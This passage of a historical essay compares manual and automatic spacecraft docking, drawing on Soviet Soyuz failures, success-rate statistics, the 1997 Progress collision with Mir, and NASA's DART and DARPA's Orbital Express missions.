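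RIPI calls the docking a success on the first attempt, which is true but generous, because the two craft never made an electrical connection. They stayed mechanically joined for three and a half hours, but most likely the probe caught in the cone without pulling them fully together. The approach had also used nearly all of the chaser's propellant, according to Zak in *The USSR achieves the world's first fully automated docking in space*, which would have made a second attempt difficult.

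A sensor fault then put Kosmos 186 on a steep path during its return to Earth, though it landed softly. A control failure triggered Kosmos 188's self-destruct charge, which destroyed the craft during its descent.

A second pair, Kosmos 212 and 213, docked and landed safely in April 1968. Boris Chertok, the deputy chief designer responsible for control systems, later counted all of these flights as successes, including the one that exploded. His memoir, *Rockets and People* (Chertok 2011), is still the most detailed account of what went wrong afterwards. He is often hard on himself and his colleagues, but he was judging a system he had built, and he chaired several of the inquiries into its failures.

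### The Soviet tally

The table lists the attempts where it is reasonably clear who or what was steering. It leaves out many uneventful dockings, so the record looks worse than it was.

| Date | Chaser and target | Who or what steered | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 1967 | Kosmos 186, Kosmos 188 | Igla | Joined, without electrical connection | NASA |
| Apr 1968 | Kosmos 212, Kosmos 213 | Igla | Docked | Chertok |
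| Oct 1968 | Soyuz 3, Soyuz 2 | Igla, then cosmonaut | Failed | Chertok |
| Jan 1969 | Soyuz 4, Soyuz 5 | Igla, then cosmonaut | Docked | Chertok |
| Oct 1969 | Soyuz 8, Soyuz 7 | Igla failed, then cosmonaut | Failed | Gerovitch |
| Apr 1971 | Soyuz 10, Salyut 1 | Automatic to 180 m, then cosmonaut | Caught, but not pulled together | Hinman and Bushman for the steering |
| July 1974 | Soyuz 14, Salyut 3 | Igla | Docked | Chertok |
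| Aug 1974 | Soyuz 15, Salyut 3 | Igla | Failed | Chertok |
| Oct 1976 | Soyuz 23, Salyut 5 | Igla | Failed | Chertok |
| Oct 1977 | Soyuz 25, Salyut 6 | Igla to 100 m, then cosmonaut | Failed | Chertok |
| Jan 1978 | Progress 1, Salyut 6 | Igla, no crew aboard | Docked | Hinman and Bushman |
| Dec 1979 | Soyuz T, Salyut 6 | Igla and computer, no crew aboard | Docked on second attempt | Chertok |
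| June 1980 | Soyuz T-2, Salyut 6 | Computer to about 200 m, then cosmonaut | Docked | Chertok |
| June 1982 | Soyuz T-6, Salyut 7 | Computer to about 800 m, then cosmonaut | Docked | Chertok |
| Apr 1983 | Soyuz T-8, Salyut 7 | Igla failed, then cosmonaut | Failed | Chertok |
| June 1985 | Soyuz T-13, Salyut 7 | Computer without Igla, then cosmonaut | Docked | Flight record |

Across all flights, crews docked on 7 of 13 attempts up to October 1977, and on 25 of 27 from then until the end of 1985. These counts leave out the 1975 meeting with Apollo, in which the American crew did the flying. Of the eight failures, four began with a fault in Igla. On Soyuz 3 and Soyuz 25, a cosmonaut took over from a working system and could not complete the docking. Soyuz 10 had trouble with its docking gear, and Soyuz 33's main engine failed during its approach in 1979.

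Uncrewed craft did better. All 33 that tried to dock between 1967 and 1985 succeeded, if Kosmos 186 counts. But 30 of those flights came after October 1977, when crews rarely failed either. Cargo ships could also back off and try again two days later. The batteries on a 1970s Soyuz ferry lasted only about two days in all, so its crew usually had one chance.

### Taking over: Soyuz 3 to Soyuz 8

After two automatic dockings, the designers wanted Soyuz 3 to dock automatically with a cosmonaut aboard. Kamanin and the cosmonauts wanted the cosmonaut aboard to do the docking himself. They compromised by having Igla bring Soyuz 3 to within about 200 m of the uncrewed Soyuz 2, after which Georgi Beregovoi, a 47-year-old test pilot, would steer.

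The timetable put the manual part of the docking on Beregovoi's first orbit, in darkness. He would have to steer by four lights on the target, two steady and two blinking, at the corners of a trapezoid, and move his craft until they formed a straight line. Mark Gallay, a famous test pilot who advised the bureau, warned that this was too much to ask of a man who had never been weightless, and suggested giving him a day to get used to it. The planners replied that they had neither the propellant nor the supplies for an extra day.

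On 26 October 1968 Igla completed the automatic approach, and Beregovoi took over. He could see the lights but could not get them to line up, because he did not realise that one craft was upside down relative to the other. The automatic approach had used 30 kg of propellant, and he used more than 40 kg in two minutes. When the Sun came up he saw what was wrong, but he had too little propellant left to try again. He later admitted that he had also caught the control stick while looking in a bag for a camera, which set the spacecraft spinning.

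Many engineers blamed human error for the failure. Beregovoi said that the controls were far too sensitive for a person, and that the simulator had never shown him an upside-down target or the antenna that would have let him recognize one. Chertok largely sided with him. He thought the designers had made a man "the decisive yet least reliable link" in a job that the automatic system had already done twice.

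Mishin had to show that a pilot could dock a Soyuz by hand. The minister responsible pressed him to use the automatic system for the next attempt, but he refused. Vladimir Shatalov practised 800 dockings on a simulator, though later crews had to do only 150. This time the planners gave him a day in orbit first and scheduled the docking in daylight. On 16 January 1969 Igla brought Soyuz 4 close to Soyuz 5, and Shatalov docked without difficulty. Two of the men on Soyuz 5 then put on spacesuits and climbed across. Since the planners had changed the training, the timing and the lighting all at once, nobody can tell which change made the difference.

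In October 1969 Shatalov tried again in Soyuz 8, with Soyuz 7 as his target. The automatic system, Igla, failed when the two ships were about 1 km apart. The crew asked the ground for permission to approach manually, but the ground was slow to give it. By the time the crew were allowed to take over, the ships had drifted to about 3 km apart, too far to try.

Controllers brought the ships together again the next day, to within about 17 m by Gerovitch's account. Shatalov still could not dock, because he had no instrument to measure his approach speed. American crews in that situation could use charts and a sextant, but the Soviet designers had supplied no backup. Officials blamed the crew anyway, according to Gerovitch. Chertok writes that he and his colleagues privately blamed themselves, and that the failure prompted work on a separate instrument to measure distance and speed.

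Shatalov later helped write a textbook on spacecraft computers. In an extract in *Human Being and Computer* (Shatalov, 1986), he accepted that a computer could do most of a cosmonaut's jobs and calculate faster and more accurately. But he thought it was bad at judging a whole situation and at finding another way when the usual one failed.

### Soyuz 10 and Soyuz 15

Shatalov's third docking flight was to Salyut 1, the first space station, in April 1971. The automatic system brought Soyuz 10 to within 180 m of the station, and he steered it in. The probe caught, but the two craft never closed up tightly enough for the crew to open the hatch. Hinman and Bushman, working from what was public at the time, mistakenly write that he completed the docking. Shatalov had steered well, but nobody had arranged for the capsule's automatic attitude control to switch off at the right moment. Investigators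 concluded that it had kept firing thrusters after contact, swinging the craft about until part of the docking gear broke. The crew stayed attached for about five and a half hours and then went home.

Igla's most dangerous failure came in August 1974, when Soyuz 15 was carrying Gennady Sarafanov and Lev Demin to the station Salyut 3. When the ship was 350 m from the station, Igla measured the distance as 20 km. The programme set a closing speed of 20 m/s (72 km/h) for that distance, so the ship turned, fired its engine and sped up towards the station.

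At full speed the ship would have covered the 350 m in less than 18 seconds. Even allowing for acceleration, the crew had well under a minute to understand what was happening. The ship avoided a collision because its long-range programme deliberately added some sideways speed, which made it miss the station by about 40 m. Igla then lost its lock, found the station again and repeated the error. Chertok counts two more fly-bys before the ground ordered the system off, while Gerovitch describes only one more. Sarafanov and Demin asked to try docking by hand, but the ground refused because they were short of propellant, and they came home.

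The argument over blame began immediately. Engineers said the crew should have recognised the fault and switched Igla off after the first pass. Training officials replied that this failure was not on the list of emergencies, so nobody had taught the crew to spot it. A Soyuz was due to dock with an American Apollo the following year, and NASA wanted to know what had happened. Gerovitch argues that it suited the Soviet side to blame the men rather than the machine. Both cosmonauts received official reprimands, and neither flew again.

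Yet the bureau's own response suggests it knew that two careless men had not caused the error. Chertok's inquiry quickly traced the error to a fault in Igla, and the makers modified the equipment. The inquiry also led to a group of specialists at Mission Control, including Igla's designers, to watch each approach and advise the flight director on the spot. According to Gerovitch, cosmonauts also became responsible for steering the last 200 to 300 m.

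In October 1976, as Soyuz 23 approached Salyut 5, Igla's reading of the line-of-sight rate began to jump. The thrusters responded to every jump, wasting propellant and rocking the ship. The crew did not react, but the group of specialists on the ground saw the problem in the data and had the approach stopped.

Armen Mnatsakanyan, the head of the institute that made Igla, told the inquiry that further use of it was "tantamount to death". He wanted more resources for its successor, Kurs. The ministry sacked him in January 1977. Investigators never found the cause of the jumps, so they settled for measuring them at the factory and rejecting the worst sets. Soyuz 24 docked using Igla a month after he was sacked.

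### Soyuz 25 and the return to automatic docking

The pilot was responsible for the next failure. In October 1977 Vladimir Kovalyonok and Valery Ryumin, both on their first flight, approached the new station Salyut 6 in Soyuz 25. Igla worked properly, and at 100 m the crew switched to manual control as planned and steered to within about a metre of the docking port.

They stopped there because they thought they were looking at the underside of the station, but they were in front of the port, at an angle of about 2°. The docking gear could handle up to 4°, but the simulator reproduced the view accurately only up to 1°, so the crew had never seen the port at a 2° angle. They backed away and tried again, without success, until they had used all the propellant set aside for docking. They did not have enough left to move clear, so they drifted close to the station for several orbits, with a real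 risk of hitting it.

Kovalyonok and Ryumin stopped when the picture looked wrong, as they had been trained to do, but their training had given them a wrong idea of how it should look. They were the first Soviet crew to return without being made Heroes of the Soviet Union. Mission planners stopped sending up all-beginner crews and made automatic docking the rule, with cosmonauts to take over only if the automatic system failed.

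Three months later, in January 1978, the first Progress cargo ship docked with Salyut 6 and pumped fuel into its tanks. Progress was an uncrewed Soyuz that used Igla all the way to contact. By the end of 1985, 25 cargo ships of this type had flown to Salyut 6 and Salyut 7, and all had docked. Hinman and Bushman credit Kosmos 772 with the first docking of this kind, in September 1975. That is probably a mistake, since Chertok lists Kosmos 772 only as a test flight of a new model of Soyuz. The uncrewed Soyuz 20 did reach Salyut 4 that November.

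### Who steered the last few hundred metres?

The sources disagree on how closely anyone followed these rules. Gerovitch writes that crews steered from 200 or 300 m after Soyuz 15, and that the automatic system took over again after Soyuz 25. But Chertok writes that Soyuz 23, which flew between the two, was supposed to dock automatically. Hinman and Bushman report that in the years after Soyuz 25, crews of the new Soyuz T "routinely" overrode the automatic system and docked by hand.

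Chertok also says that crews on Soyuz T flights usually finished the docking themselves, but in his account they had no choice, because the automatic system kept shutting itself down. Hinman and Bushman also mention computer overloads and lost radar signals, so they may be describing the same events. Neither source gives a flight-by-flight count, and Portree (1995) warned in *Mir Hardware Heritage* that Russian sources on these programmes often conflict. It seems most likely that automatic docking was the official rule for crews after 1977 and that manual docking remained common.

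Soyuz T, the first Soyuz with a digital computer, had a new cause of shutdowns. The computer used Igla's measurements to predict the approach, and stopped the approach if the prediction and the measurements disagreed. On the first uncrewed attempt, in December 1979, controllers sent the computer instructions during its five-second self-test, and the spacecraft did not dock until the next day. On Soyuz T-2, in June 1980, the programmers had programmed the computer for a faster approach than the real one, so it switched off the automatic control at about 200 m and the crew docked by hand.

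Two years later, Soyuz T-6 carried the first French cosmonaut. About 800 m from Salyut 7, the computer flagged both sets of rotation sensors as failed and shut down the automatic system while the ship was still turning. Vladimir Dzhanibekov switched to manual control within seconds and stopped the turn. The ship was out of radio contact for the next ten minutes. When it came back into range, it was 100 m from the station and everything was in order. Dzhanibekov asked for permission to dock and got it at once.

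The computer had the wrong figures for how easily that particular ship would turn, because one group of engineers had given them to another over the telephone. The sensors were fine. The pilot saved the docking after the automatic system failed, but people had caused the fault. Dzhanibekov had also practised taking over from as far away as 1,500 m, which neither Beregovoi nor the crew of Soyuz 15 had done.

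### Docking without Igla

On Soyuz T-8, in April 1983, Igla's main antenna jammed before the approach began. Controllers worked through the night to find a way to fly most of the distance by calculation alone, and their method brought the ship to within 3 km of Salyut 7. The crew waited half an hour for permission to continue by hand. They took another 15 minutes to get within about 200 m, just as both craft passed into the Earth's shadow. Without radar or light, the crew could not judge their approach, so they dived under the station to avoid hitting it. At sunrise they were 3 km away again, with too little propellant for another try.

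Chertok's inquiry recommended preparing a proper method for the next time this happened. His colleagues wrote a programme that let the onboard computer work out the approach from the crew's sightings, without Igla.

In February 1985, the empty Salyut 7 station stopped responding after what Chertok calls a small human error on the ground. It lost all power and began to freeze. No automatic system of the time could have docked with it, because it could not respond to Igla's signals or turn to face an approaching ship.

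Dzhanibekov and Viktor Savinykh went up in Soyuz T-13 on 6 June. Ground radar tracked the dead station, and the computer used the new method to bring them within a few kilometres of it, in daylight. Dzhanibekov then steered by eye while Savinykh read off the distance from a hand-held laser. They paused at about 200 m to check their speed, flew round to the port and docked on 8 June. The air inside was so cold that they worked in fur hats, and it took them days to restore power.

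## Does the difference in success show that manual control was better?

The difference in success does not show that manual control was better. Only one of the 63 American crews that reached a docking target failed to dock, while six of the first 13 Soviet crews failed. That gap is too large to put down to luck, but the two space programmes also had different radars, computers, training and rules about who could decide what. Soviet pilots were steering when several of the dockings failed, and when Soyuz craft docked both manually and automatically, neither method did clearly better.

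### Sorting the Soviet failures

Eight crewed Soviet flights tried and failed to dock between 1968 and 1985. The causes in this table come mainly from Chertok and Gerovitch.

| Flight | First thing to go wrong | Who was steering at the end | What made it worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soyuz 3, 1968 | Pilot misread the target's lights | Cosmonaut | Darkness, sensitive controls, training, propellant |
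| Soyuz 8, 1969 | Igla failed | Cosmonaut | Wait for permission, no speed measurement, training |
| Soyuz 10, 1971 | Thrusters kept firing after contact and broke the docking gear | Cosmonaut, until contact | |
| Soyuz 15, 1974 | Igla measured the distance wrongly | Automatic system | Training, propellant, ground refused a manual attempt |
| Soyuz 23, 1976 | Igla's readings jumped about | Automatic system | Propellant |
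| Soyuz 25, 1977 | Crew misread the view of the port | Cosmonaut | Training, propellant |
| Soyuz 33, 1979 | Main engine failed | Made no difference | |
| Soyuz T-8, 1983 | Igla's antenna jammed | Cosmonaut | Darkness, no speed measurement, wait for permission, training, propellant |

Igla caused the first fault in four of the eight failures, and the crews caused it in two. But cosmonauts were steering at the end in five of the failures, and the automatic system in two. The count of first faults is more useful for deciding whether to trust Igla. Who was steering matters more for judging whether a person at the controls will save a docking, and the pilots did badly by that measure.

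The last column is probably more informative than either count. Poor training contributed to five of the eight failures, and so did a shortage of propellant. According to Gerovitch, Chertok later admitted that the designers had not properly prepared the Soyuz 8 crew for a failure of the automatic approach. *Soviet docking (4 of 4)* (Brody, 1990) reports that Vladimir Titov, the Soyuz T-8 commander, said afterwards that he had never trained for a manual approach and docking. On three flights, the crew also had to wait for permission to take over, or did not get it.

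Sources can disagree even about the basic facts. In the same piece, Brody attributed the failure of Soyuz 25 to a faulty docking fixture. Chertok later wrote that the crew backed away from a port they did not recognise. His account is much more detailed, and he had access to the investigation. There were only eight failures, so this one correction doubles the number that began with a crew's mistake.

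### How much the numbers can settle

A perfect record does not mean that the chance of failure is zero. Suppose that every attempt has the same chance p of failing. The chance of making n attempts without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate still reasonably compatible with a perfect record, set that chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives

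p ≈ 3/n.

It makes sense to leave Gemini 9 out of the American count, because no pilot could have docked with a target that still had its cover on. That leaves 62 missions without a failure, which gives a 95% upper limit on the failure rate of 3/62, or 4.8%. So the true failure rate of American manual docking could have been as high as about one in 20. With Gemini 9 included, there was one failure in 63 missions, and a 95% interval for the failure rate runs from almost zero to 8.5%.

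Six of the Soviet crews' 13 attempts failed, a rate of 46%, with a 95% interval from 19% to 75%. The interval is wide, but all of it lies above the American one.

Most of the American missions were Shuttle flights in the 1990s and later, though, so a fairer comparison uses only the 17 successful missions from 1966 to 1975. Their upper limit is 3/17, or about 18%, which only just misses the bottom of the Soviet interval. There is also a more direct test. Put those 17 missions together with the 13 Soviet ones and scatter six failures among the 30 at random. The chance that all six land on Soviet flights is

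C(13, 6) / C(30, 6) = 1,716 / 593,775 ≈ 0.3%.

Even if you count Gemini 9 as an American failure, the chance of a split at least this lopsided is only 1.2%, so the Americans really were better at docking in those years.

The American pilots' success doesn't show that manual control was the better method. All 33 uncrewed Soviet craft that tried to dock by the end of 1985 also succeeded, if the incomplete docking of Kosmos 186 counts. The upper limit on their failure rate is 3/33, or 9%. A true failure rate of 3% would be consistent with both records. Showing that either method failed less than once in 100 attempts would have taken about 300 dockings in a row without a failure.

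Soviet planners had far less evidence when they argued about Soyuz 3 in 1968, because the automatic system had made only two docking attempts, both successful. The 3/n shortcut doesn't work for numbers that small, but solving the equation exactly shows that two successes in two attempts are compatible with a failure rate as high as 78%. Chertok had a point when he complained that the designers had given a man a job the machine had already done twice, but two successes were not much evidence that the machine was reliable.

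These calculations also all assume that the failure rate stayed the same, which it almost certainly did not. Oberg (1997), in *Soyuz Landing Historical Reliability Study*, reviewed the flights of 186 Soyuz-type craft and found that failures were heavily concentrated in the early years. He was studying undocking and landing, but the docking failures follow the same pattern, with six of the eight occurring before the end of 1977. The Soviet interval is therefore for an average failure rate across equipment that engineers kept changing.

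Some published success rates measure something other than docking. Brody quotes a 50% success rate from a 1988 book by Clark for crewed flights to the early Salyut stations. But Clark was counting whole missions, and his failures include a launch that never reached orbit and Soyuz 11, whose crew docked successfully and died on the way home. Nine of the ten flights he counted reached orbit, and six of those nine docked and got their crews aboard.

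### When the same spacecraft docked both ways

Comparing manual and automatic dockings of Soyuz is fairer than comparing the two countries, because cosmonauts and the automatic system, Igla, both docked it using much the same hardware. Up to October 1977, cosmonauts took over from a working automatic approach on at least six flights. They docked on Soyuz 4, 11 and 24, and failed to dock on Soyuz 3, 10 and 25. The takeover on Soyuz 11 was hurried. Brody (1990), in *Soviet docking (2 of 4)*, reports that Georgi Dobrovolsky took the controls 100 m from the station at 0.9 m/s, nine times the speed that a common rule of thumb allows at that distance, and slowed to 0.3 m/s by 60 m.

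In the same years the automatic system docked four times, three of them with nobody aboard, and broke down three times, on Soyuz 8, 15 and 23. The pilots therefore succeeded in three of six attempts and the automatic system in four of seven.

Three more crews docked, on Soyuz 17, 18 and 21, but it is less clear whether the pilots or the automatic system steered them in. If all three count as manual, the pilots succeeded six times out of nine and the automatic system four out of seven. If they count as automatic, the pilots succeeded three times out of six and the automatic system seven out of ten. These numbers are too small to establish a difference.

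The scoring is also a bit unfair. On Soyuz 10 and Kosmos 186 the docking gear caught but did not pull the craft fully together, yet the usual count makes the piloted flight a failure and the automatic one a success. If both count as dockings, the pilots succeeded four times out of six and the automatic system four out of seven. But the pilots had an easier task. Igla had to find the target and cover many kilometres, while the pilots took over for only the last few hundred metres at most. When Igla broke down on the way, the failure counted against the automatic system, not the pilots.

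After 1977 almost every docking attempt succeeded, 25 of 27 by crews and all 30 by uncrewed craft. The official rule for crews had just changed from manual to automatic docking, but this probably doesn't explain the improvement, because crews on the new Soyuz T often finished docking by hand and usually succeeded. Both methods improved at about the same time, so the most likely explanation is something they shared, such as better equipment, better preparation and the specialists who now watched each approach from the ground.

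### What else differed between the two programmes

American pilots had a radar and a digital computer to work out how to act on its readings, while Soyuz had only analogue circuits until the end of the 1970s. Lack of room on the Soviet craft does not fully explain the difference. Gerovitch quotes Chertok's rueful comparison of Gemini, which weighed 3.8 tons, with the older Vostok, which weighed almost a ton more but had neither a rendezvous radar nor a digital computer.

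Chertok thought that even a very simple onboard computer would have prevented a good deal of trouble. It could have cut off Beregovoi's wasteful manoeuvring on Soyuz 3 and saved the propellant for another automatic attempt. On Soyuz 15 it could have recognised that Igla's distance measurement was wrong, or at least switched the system off. If he was right, the lack of a computer contributed to one failure under manual control and one under automatic control.

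American crews also had more to fall back on when something broke. In the opening pages of *The Partnership*, NASA's history of the Apollo-Soyuz flight, a NASA contributor recalls worrying before the joint mission that cosmonauts would land when a component failed, whereas NASA's crews would switch to a spare and try to carry on. Soviet designers were proud of their duplicated automatic equipment, but Soyuz 8 and Soyuz 15 lacked the backup that mattered most on those flights, a second way to measure distance and speed.

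Training varied a lot even among Soviet pilots. Shatalov did 800 simulated dockings before Soyuz 4. Beregovoi had prepared for Soyuz 3 on a simulator whose manual controls, according to Kamanin, the head of cosmonaut training, did not fully match those in the spacecraft. Beregovoi's failure is little evidence about pilots in general, because he was sent up to use unfamiliar controls in the dark.

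Soviet crews also often lacked the authority to use their manual controls. While the Soyuz 8 crew waited for permission, the distance to the target tripled. NASA's crews relied on the ground too, and Houston suggested the trick that saved the Apollo 14 docking. But according to Ponomareva, Apollo's guidance system allowed a single astronaut to get home from any point in lunar orbit without information from Earth. The Soviet results are therefore a poor guide to what a pilot with both manual controls and the authority to use them could do.

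A stopped automatic approach was also recorded differently depending on whether a crew was aboard. An uncrewed craft could back off and try again, and a successful second attempt counted as an automatic docking. If a crew was aboard, they took over and the docking counted as manual. Takeovers may make the automatic system look less capable than it was, because it rarely got a second attempt on a crewed flight. Chertok noted that the automatic system had docked the uncrewed version of Soyuz T but usually stopped during the final approach when people were aboard. He gave no reason for the difference.

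People could also rescue a docking without steering the spacecraft. In June 1990 a computer on Kristall, an uncrewed module on its way to the station Mir, detected a thruster fault and broke off the docking. Controllers on the ground switched to a backup set of thrusters and the module docked, as Brody reports.

### What participants and historians concluded

Kamanin thought the Soviet Union had lost the race to the Moon because of automation. "We could have been first on the Moon," he wrote in his diary in December 1968. His best argument was that the designers spent years trying to make Soyuz dock by itself while Gemini crews were already docking by hand and learning what Apollo needed. After Soyuz 8 he also wrote that everything on the ship was designed on the assumption that the automatic equipment would work flawlessly, and that when it failed the crew had no reliable way to take control.

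That second complaint holds up well, but the claim about the Moon is much weaker. The Soviet lunar programme had rival design bureaus competing for the same work, and its N1 rocket never flew successfully. In 1967 and 1968 the Soviet Union also made a series of uncrewed test flights for a crewed trip round the Moon, but only two of the craft got round, and one of those crashed on landing. Better manual docking would not have fixed any of this. Kamanin was also defending the pilots he trained, but later that month he admitted in his diary that the designers were probably right in the long run to want fully automatic crewed ships.

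Ponomareva also blames automation for the Soviet delay, and she gives the better account of why pilots were useful. Mercury was too light to carry much duplicate equipment, so its designers used the astronaut as the backup. She argues that the pilots' skill on Gemini let engineers build a reliable system out of unreliable parts. Gemini crews docked despite computer and radar failures, which supports her view. So do Soyuz T-2, T-6 and T-13, on which cosmonauts docked when the automatic system could not. But equipment also failed on Soyuz 8 and Soyuz T-8, and those pilots were unable to dock. Skill could make up for a broken part if the pilot still had some way to judge distance and speed.

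Chertok, by contrast, argued that the Soviet Union was right not to copy the American approach and that automatic docking became one of its strengths. He was hardly neutral, but by 1985 the results supported him. Cargo ships had kept two space stations supplied without risking a crew on each delivery, which the United States could not do. That is a strong case for having automatic docking, whether or not the machine is the better pilot. Chertok still thought a crew should be able to take over when the automatic system failed, provided that the designers gave them proper instruments and that they had rehearsed every foreseeable failure on the ground.

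The historian Gerovitch argues that a mission's outcome often depended on how well the designers had fitted the cosmonauts into a system that included the ground, "not how much or how little the cosmonauts did". He therefore thinks the choice between human and machine is the wrong one to argue about. On Soyuz 15, the designers kept the crew watching passively, in what he calls "cold reserve", and then blamed them for not taking over quickly.

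This fits most of the failures in the table, but after any failure someone can say that the crew were badly integrated. To test the idea, you would have to ask four questions before a flight: could the crew measure distance and speed without the automatic system, had they practised this particular failure, could they act without waiting for permission, and did they have enough propellant to try again? On Soyuz 8 the answer to the first three was no. On Soyuz T-13 the crew had a hand-held laser, three months of special training and a prepared method, and they docked with a dead station. Soyuz 33 is one exception, because its engine failed and better integration would hardly have helped.

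The American side also relied less on manual control than its reputation suggests. Mindell's *Digital Apollo*, a history of how people and computers shared the work of flying to the Moon, presents the landings as the joint work of pilots and automatic systems. It starts with the first landing, when Neil Armstrong took over from the automatic system after a computer alarm, which admirers treated as a triumph of human over machine. An earlier argument for pilots also relied on success rates. According to a review of the book in Strategic Studies Quarterly, supporters of the X-15 rocket plane credited its high success rate to its pilots and concluded that astronauts should be pilots too.

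Rendezvous was also shared between crew and computer. For the long approach, Brody thought it made almost no difference whether an astronaut watching a timer pressed the button or the computer fired the engine, since a computer had calculated the burn either way. The pilot's own judgement mattered mainly in the last few hundred metres, where Soviet crews also steered on many of their flights.

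## Why is most docking automatic today, and what do people still do?

Most spacecraft now dock automatically because automatic systems have become reliable and can work with nobody aboard. The Shuttle, which retired in 2011, was the last craft whose crews routinely docked by hand. Russian, American and Chinese ships steer themselves to the port unless something goes wrong. People still decide whether an approach should continue, work out what has broken, and occasionally take the controls. Both manual and automatic control have led to collisions. In 1997 a cosmonaut steering a cargo ship by remote control hit the space station Mir, and in 2005 an uncrewed NASA craft that nobody could control hit the satellite it was approaching.

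### Kurs and its backup

Kurs, the radio system that replaced Igla, came into use in 1986. According to Hinman and Bushman, the station no longer had to turn to face the chaser, because the chaser could fly round to the port. Turning Mir, which eventually weighed about 100 tonnes, would have taken a lot of propellant. Kurs avoided that, but the chaser had to burn more of its own propellant.

A ship using Kurs made a correction about 97 km from Mir and then coasted to a point 1.5 km away. It braked from there until it was 200 m away, and covered the last 10 m at about 0.2 m/s. If the main radar failed, the computer switched to a spare and continued the approach. But it readily aborted for other faults, and failing any one of about 100 checks could send the ship back out to about 100 km.

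Russian engineers added TORU in the early 1990s as a manual backup. A cosmonaut on the station watches video from a camera on the cargo ship and steers the ship with hand controllers like those in a Soyuz. A radio link carries the commands to the ship's thrusters. Stephen Ellis, who studied human factors at NASA's Ames Research Center, describes the system in *Collision in Space* and writes that the normal flight rules allowed a cosmonaut to take over only when the ship was within 1 km of the station. If Kurs failed farther out, the ship had to abort.

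In 1994, a Progress cargo ship failed to dock automatically with Mir, then bumped into the station on its second try. A few days later, Yuri Malenchenko, a cosmonaut on the station, used TORU to dock the ship by remote control.

Kurs has changed since then. RussianSpaceWeb's *The Kurs-NA docking system for Soyuz MS* explains that engineers started work in 2003 on a version with almost no analogue signal processing. The Moscow Times' *Russian Spacecraft Fails to Dock With Space Station* (2012) reported that in the new version's first test at the International Space Station, in July 2012, two attempts to dock a Progress failed in one morning. The Progress docked a few days later. The new version measures closing speed to within 1.5 cm/s, according to RIPI, the institute that developed it. RIPI also counts more than 300 dockings with its systems, but doesn't say how many attempts failed.

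### The collision with Mir

The 1997 collision happened during a test that Russia ran largely to save money. After the Soviet Union broke up, Kurs equipment had to come from Ukraine, and each cargo ship burned up in the atmosphere with its set still aboard. NASA's *Mir-Progress Collision* says that rising prices had made the system unaffordable. If cosmonauts could use TORU from much further away, cargo ships might not need Kurs.

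In the first test, on 4 March 1997, Mir's commander, Vasili Tsibliyev, took over a Progress 8 km from the station. No picture appeared on his screen, so he broke off the approach and steered the Progress clear using what he and his crewmates could see through the windows. They guessed that it missed the station by between 30 and 200 m.

Engineers suspected that the Kurs radar had interfered with the picture, so they switched the radar off for the next test. This also left Tsibliyev without its measurements of distance and speed. A hand-held laser could not replace them because he could not see the ship from Mir's windows when he needed to.

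On 25 June he took over at about 6 km. The ship was closing at an estimated 6.5 m/s instead of the planned 5 m/s, and he had to judge its speed from how fast the image of Mir grew against a grid on his screen. This is hard to do from far away. The apparent size of an object is proportional to 1/d, where d is its distance, so at a closing speed v its image grows each second by a fraction of about

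v/d

At 1 km, the station's image grows by 0.5% a second when the ship closes at 5 m/s and by 0.65% a second at 6.5 m/s. Tsibliyev had to notice that difference on a poor television picture, with clouds moving behind the station. Controllers had told him to save propellant, which gave him a reason not to brake early.

He realised that the ship was coming in too fast when it was about 250 m away, roughly a minute before impact. He braked continuously, but the ship still hit Mir at about 3 m/s. If he braked steadily, the ship must have been moving at about 5.3 m/s when he started and needed about 370 m to stop. Braking some 20 seconds earlier might therefore have been enough to stop in time, though the figures are too rough to be sure.

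The ship struck a solar panel and punctured the hull of Spektr, one of Mir's modules. At the rate the air was escaping, the crew had about 28 minutes before they would have to abandon the station. The flight engineer, Aleksandr Lazutkin, had seen the impact through a window, so they knew which module to seal. They cut and disconnected the cables running through its hatch and closed it after about 11 minutes.

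Tsibliyev made mistakes, and later simulations showed that the ship would have missed if he had done nothing in the last moments. But he had gotten only two days of rest in four months, during which the crew had dealt with a fire, coolant leaks and power cuts. He had last practised on a TORU simulator before launch, four months earlier. His pay also depended partly on completing planned tasks, and he had already failed to complete the March test.

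After the accident, other cosmonauts tried similar approaches in a simulator, and some missed the port or hit the station. A Russian participant said that the only cosmonaut who braked successfully had partly ignored the instructions. Ellis warns that in many of these simulations the ship was harder to control than the real one. The results still suggest that the test was too difficult even for a well-rested pilot.

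The collision is good evidence against the design of this test but weaker evidence against manual control. TORU had worked when cosmonauts used it within 200 m, but for this test the planners extended the range thirtyfold and turned off the instrument that would have shown Tsibliyev his speed.

### DART and Orbital Express

NASA's DART (Demonstration of Autonomous Rendezvous Technology), by contrast, launched on 15 April 2005 with no means of receiving commands. It was meant to approach MUBLCOM, an old military communications satellite, and manoeuvre around it without help. Controllers could watch its data but could not intervene.

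The trouble began when DART's navigation receiver gave a speed that was wrong by about 0.6 m/s. The computer kept a running estimate of the spacecraft's position and compared it with the measurements. If they differed too much, it dropped the estimate and started again from the measured values, which included the wrong speed, so the estimate soon went wrong again. NASA's investigators found that these restarts happened about every three minutes. In that time, a 0.6 m/s error can put the estimated position off by more than 100 m.

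DART kept firing its thrusters to correct its path and used far more propellant than planned. It carried a more accurate optical sensor for working close to the satellite, but the software would make full use of it only after DART passed close enough to a set point in space. DART passed slightly too far away. Its collision-avoidance software relied on the same faulty navigation data.

About 11 hours into a planned 24-hour mission, DART detected that it was short of propellant and began to leave. It had hit the MUBLCOM satellite almost four minutes earlier, but the satellite survived.

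DART and the Progress at Mir had much the same problem. Tsibliyev had no measurement of speed, DART's computer had a wrong one, and neither had an independent measurement to correct the error. Replacing DART's computer with a person would have helped only if that person could have seen the satellite or read another instrument. A radio link might also have helped, since controllers noticed errors in the navigation data hours before the collision.

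European engineers dealt with this risk differently on the ATV, a cargo ship that flew to the International Space Station. They gave it a separate computer, with its own software, to monitor the approach and back the ship away if necessary. The station's crew could also make the ship retreat by pressing a button. All five ATVs docked automatically between 2008 and 2014.

American spacecraft first docked fully automatically in 2007, forty years after Soviet spacecraft did. Orbital Express, a project of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, launched two satellites joined together. In May, one released the other, backed off about 10 m and captured it again with nobody steering. The satellites later repeated this from greater distances, and the mission also tested transferring fuel and replacing a battery.

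Orbital Express also had a fault during one exercise, when a sensor computer failed and the satellites drifted several kilometres apart. Controllers could still send commands, and they brought the two back together over about a week. Being able to send those commands probably mattered as much to the project's success as the quality of its automatic steering.

### NASA's rule for commercial crews

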